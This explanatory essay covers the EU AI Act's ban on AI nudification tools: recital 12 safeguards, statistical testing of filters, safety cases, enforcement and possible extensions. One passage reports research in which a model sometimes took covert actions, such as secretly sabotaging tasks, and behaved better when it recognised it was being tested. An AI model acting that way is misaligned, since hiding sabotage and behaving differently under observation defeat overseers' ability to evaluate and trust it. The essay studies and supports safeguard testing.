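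A company can also build a product specifically for consensual intimate images. Under recital 12, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A tester could check this by uploading a volunteer's photo without the volunteer's approval.

Testers can't use volunteers to check a safeguard against child sexual abuse material, and the test itself could be a crime. The legislation exempts cases in which national law recognises a "without right" defence, and recital 13 includes legitimate compliance testing among these. A tester who works in several countries would still have to check each country's law. Testing the filter only on written requests, before the model generates anything, is safer but doesn't show what the model would produce if a request got through.

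### Eight safeguards and their evidence

Recital 12 contains a list of safeguards that providers could use. It is a list of examples, so a provider doesn't need all of them. For the photo editor, they might work as follows:

| Safeguard | Example | What an outsider could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Remove sexual images and known abuse material from the training data | The list of data sources, the removal records, and a random sample of what remains |
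| Refusal training | Train the model to decline requests to undress people | Refusal rates on requests that the model did not see in training |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Add hidden instructions against nudity and limit which parts of a photo the editor can change | The instructions, the settings, and results with and without them |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check each request and uploaded photo before editing starts | Decisions on a mixture of forbidden, disguised and harmless requests |
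| Classifiers and filters | Check each finished image before the customer sees it | Missed violations and false alarms on labelled images |
| Usage restrictions | Disable edits to photos of people for unverified accounts | The account rules, and attempts to break them from test accounts |
| Abuse detection | Flag accounts that repeatedly make blocked requests | How quickly the system flags planted test accounts |
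| Notice and action | Let victims report images, then remove them and fix the cause | Response times to test reports, and dated records of each fix |

An outsider with ordinary accounts can test refusals, usage restrictions and responses to reports without the provider's help. Checking data cleaning and hidden instructions requires access to the company. Data cleaning is also the hardest safeguard to link to a result, because a model that has seen ordinary portraits and lawful nude paintings may be able to combine them into a forbidden image even if the provider removed every such image from the training data.

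Testing the whole editor shows how often forbidden images reach a customer, but not which safeguard stopped the rest. The provider can find out whether each safeguard contributes anything by switching them off one at a time in a closed test system. An auditor should ask for these results, because a filter that never blocks anything may be redundant or broken.

### Training a model to follow written rules

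Older refusal training mostly taught models from examples of good and bad answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI also trained models on the text of its safety rules.

The model first answers requests with the relevant rule in its instructions, reasoning about how the rule applies. A second model grades the answers against the rule. The researchers then remove the rule from the instructions and train the model on the best answers, so that it learns to recall the rule without being shown it. Further training rewards answers that follow the rule. The resulting models resisted more attempts to get around the rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

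In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used deliberative alignment to teach models rules against covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task. Across 26 tests, OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and they found that this recognition made covert actions rarer. The improvement in real use may therefore be smaller than in the tests.

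Both studies tested language models rather than image generators, but their findings are still relevant to the photo editor if a language model screens each request before it reaches the image generator. They suggest that training on written rules can greatly reduce violations, but the provider still needs separate filters and tests that resemble real requests. OpenAI and Google already block requests for sexual images of people, but Koever notes that users can get around these blocks.

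### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the photo editor produces a forbidden image in a share p of attempts. If attempts are independent, the probability of no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

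| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. A provider that planned 30,000 tests and had one failure could claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 6,300. It would have needed about 47,000 tests to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with one failure.

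Software can make 30,000 requests quickly, but checking the results takes longer. At five seconds per image, a person would need about 42 hours. A classifier is faster, but if it misses 20% of forbidden images, n tests with no detected failures give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(0.8n) instead of 3/n. The provider then needs 37,500 tests to support the same claim as 30,000 tests with perfect checking.

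The calculation is simple, but there are several ways to misuse it.

Testers should sample actual attempts at misuse, because a random sample of ordinary requests may contain too few of them. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to undress someone in an image, and the safeguards fail in half of these attempts. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about three attempts and 1.5 failures on average. About 22% of such samples would contain no failures, so a safeguard that fails half the time could pass. If testers sample 3,000 attempts and none produces a forbidden image, the failure rate per attempt is probably below 1 in 1,000.

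Counting variations of a request as independent tests can overstate the evidence that a safeguard works. A tester could take 30 requests and insert 1,000 names into each. If the name makes no difference, this amounts to only 30 tests, and finding no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

A provider can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is by repeating a test until it succeeds. If a safeguard's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a set of 30,000 tests will have no failures about 5% of the time. A provider that ran 20 such sets would have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures to show an auditor. It should therefore write down its test plan in advance and report every set.

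The failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose a request filter and an image filter each pass 300 tests without a failure, which would put each failure rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying these rates would give a combined rate below 1 in 10,000 after only 600 tests, but a request for a "medical illustration" might fool both filters.

A low success rate per attempt also doesn't stop a persistent user. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. If the system suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 1% per account. Abuse detection can therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better filter, as long as users can't easily open new accounts.

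A test that finds no failures applies only to the kind of use it sampled. Tests in English with photos of adults provide little evidence about requests in Greek, photos of teenagers, or bypass methods published after the tests.

### Retesting after updates

The results also apply only to the version of the system tested. They can change if the provider replaces the model, changes its hidden instructions, adjusts a filter threshold or adds a function that turns photos into video. Some updates are unavoidable because Article 5(1a) requires providers to correct reported misuse.

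A provider could run 3,000 fresh tests after each minor update and the full set of 30,000 only for each new model or major function. With 3,000 tests, it has a 95% chance of noticing if the failure rate has risen to 1 in 1,000, though it will probably miss a smaller increase.

Testing should also repeat every request that has ever got past the safeguard. These tests show whether an old fault has returned, but they don't count towards the 3/n limit, because the provider has already fixed the system to handle those requests. Training the system on the test set makes the results useless for the same reason. An outside tester can prevent that by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly.

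### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test shows that the photo editor's safeguards are adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. The main claim for the photo editor might be that users can very rarely undress a person in a photo, and that the provider quickly fixes any way they find. It depends on several smaller claims:

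| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The editor fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts | 30,000 clean tests, based on real attempts | A new way of disguising requests |
| Persistent users get few attempts | Suspensions of planted test accounts | Users who open many accounts |
| The provider quickly fixes reported failures | Dated reports and fixes | Victims who don't know where to report |
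| Customers use the version that passed the tests | Version numbers in the test records and server logs | An untested update |

The last column makes a safety case more useful than a folder of test results. If a researcher publishes a new way to disguise requests, readers can see that the first claim needs fresh evidence while the others still hold. The column also gives critics something specific to challenge.

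A safety case doesn't determine how safe a service has to be. A regulator could accept every claim in the table and still decide that 1 in 10,000 is too high for a service with millions of users.

### Who can check and fine

The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises a provider if the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also alone supervises providers of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as a chatbot built into a large social network. National authorities supervise most other providers, including a small company that builds a nudifier on someone else's model. They also supervise deployers that don't belong to the provider's group. (Some products and public uses, such as law enforcement, have separate arrangements.)

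Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep relevant data. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts. It can therefore take its own sample instead of relying on the provider's, and compare the safety case with the server logs.

If a company under investigation offers to improve its safeguards, the AI Office can make the promise binding. A promise to rerun a specified test every month would be easier to enforce than a promise to "strengthen protections". The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply with its orders. Its power to fine expires after five years, but Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, reports that under draft rules, any of six investigative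 steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover. A nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. For such a site, an order to shut down may matter more than the fine.

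Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. The European Commission has set up an online complaint tool for the systems the AI Office supervises. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used its powers under the Digital Services Act, not the new ban, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services.

The ban had little visible effect on the best-known nudifiers that day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

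A single day is too short to judge enforcement, but some countries weren't ready to enforce the ban. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has received more than 40 new positions for its work under the AI Act, Koever reports.

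### Do design duties lead to box-ticking?

A company could adopt all eight safeguards from recital 12, document each one thoroughly, and still sell an editor that undresses people. Inspectors with little time may prefer to check documents, because confirming that a filter exists takes minutes and measuring what it misses takes days. The company may also stop looking for better safeguards once it has completed the list.

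Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that their work had become a paperwork exercise.

When the Grok scandal began, the EU's Digital Services Act also already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules.

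Without a design duty, however, an authority might be unable to act until someone had been harmed. If Article 5 banned only the images, the maker of the photo editor could blame each image on the customer who requested it. The company wouldn't know which precautions were enough, and an inspector who found a weak filter couldn't object until someone misused it. Under Article 5(1a), the inspector can test the editor with volunteers' photos and act before anyone is harmed.

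The wording also provides some protection against box-ticking, because safeguards must demonstrably work to count as adequate. But this protection depends on authorities or independent testers regularly trying to get past the safeguards themselves, which will expose a filter that is documented but doesn't work. If authorities accept the provider's own summary instead, companies have good reason to produce impressive documents.

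The nine sites that stayed online exist to generate forbidden images, so nobody needs to evaluate their safeguards. Authorities need to find the operators and stop them, and better tests wouldn't make that easier.

### Could the same wording work for the other bans?

Legislators could extend Article 5(1a) to emotion inference at work and to manipulation. A tester can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, once consent is settled. The other two bans depend more on context and on effects, so the wording would suit only parts of them:

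| Part of Article 5(1a) | Emotion inference at work | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and reproducible outcome | A tester can repeat requests for an employee's emotion | A tester can reproduce tactics, but needs trials with groups of people to find changed decisions |
| Safeguards that reliably prevent it | Possible for a separate emotion tool with declared settings, much harder for free text | Possible for particular acts, such as false claims of scarcity |
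| Correction of reported misuse | Employees can report their employer | Users may not notice the manipulation |
| Deployers liable only for their purpose | Would weaken the present ban | Would weaken the present ban |

A duty on emotion inference would have to cover something the provider can observe. Legislators could require reasonable and adequate safeguards against returning emotion labels to workplace accounts with no recorded medical or safety reason. A tester could open workplace accounts, submit recordings of volunteers and apply the 3/n rule. A duty to prevent all emotion inference at work would be much harder to meet, because the provider often doesn't know where its customers use the system.

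No number of clean transcripts would support a claim about harm from manipulation. Legislators could require safeguards against specific acts, such as an AI claiming to be human, and providers could test those safeguards in large samples. The general ban would still have to cover all other manipulation.

The rule for deployers shouldn't be extended to either ban. An employer now breaks the ban on emotion inference by using a system that infers its workers' emotions, even if it didn't intend to infer them. If only purpose counted, an employer could switch on automatic call summaries, receive a note on each employee's mood, and argue that it had only wanted the summaries. The ban on manipulation covers techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a rule based only on purpose would exclude techniques that distort behaviour without being meant to.
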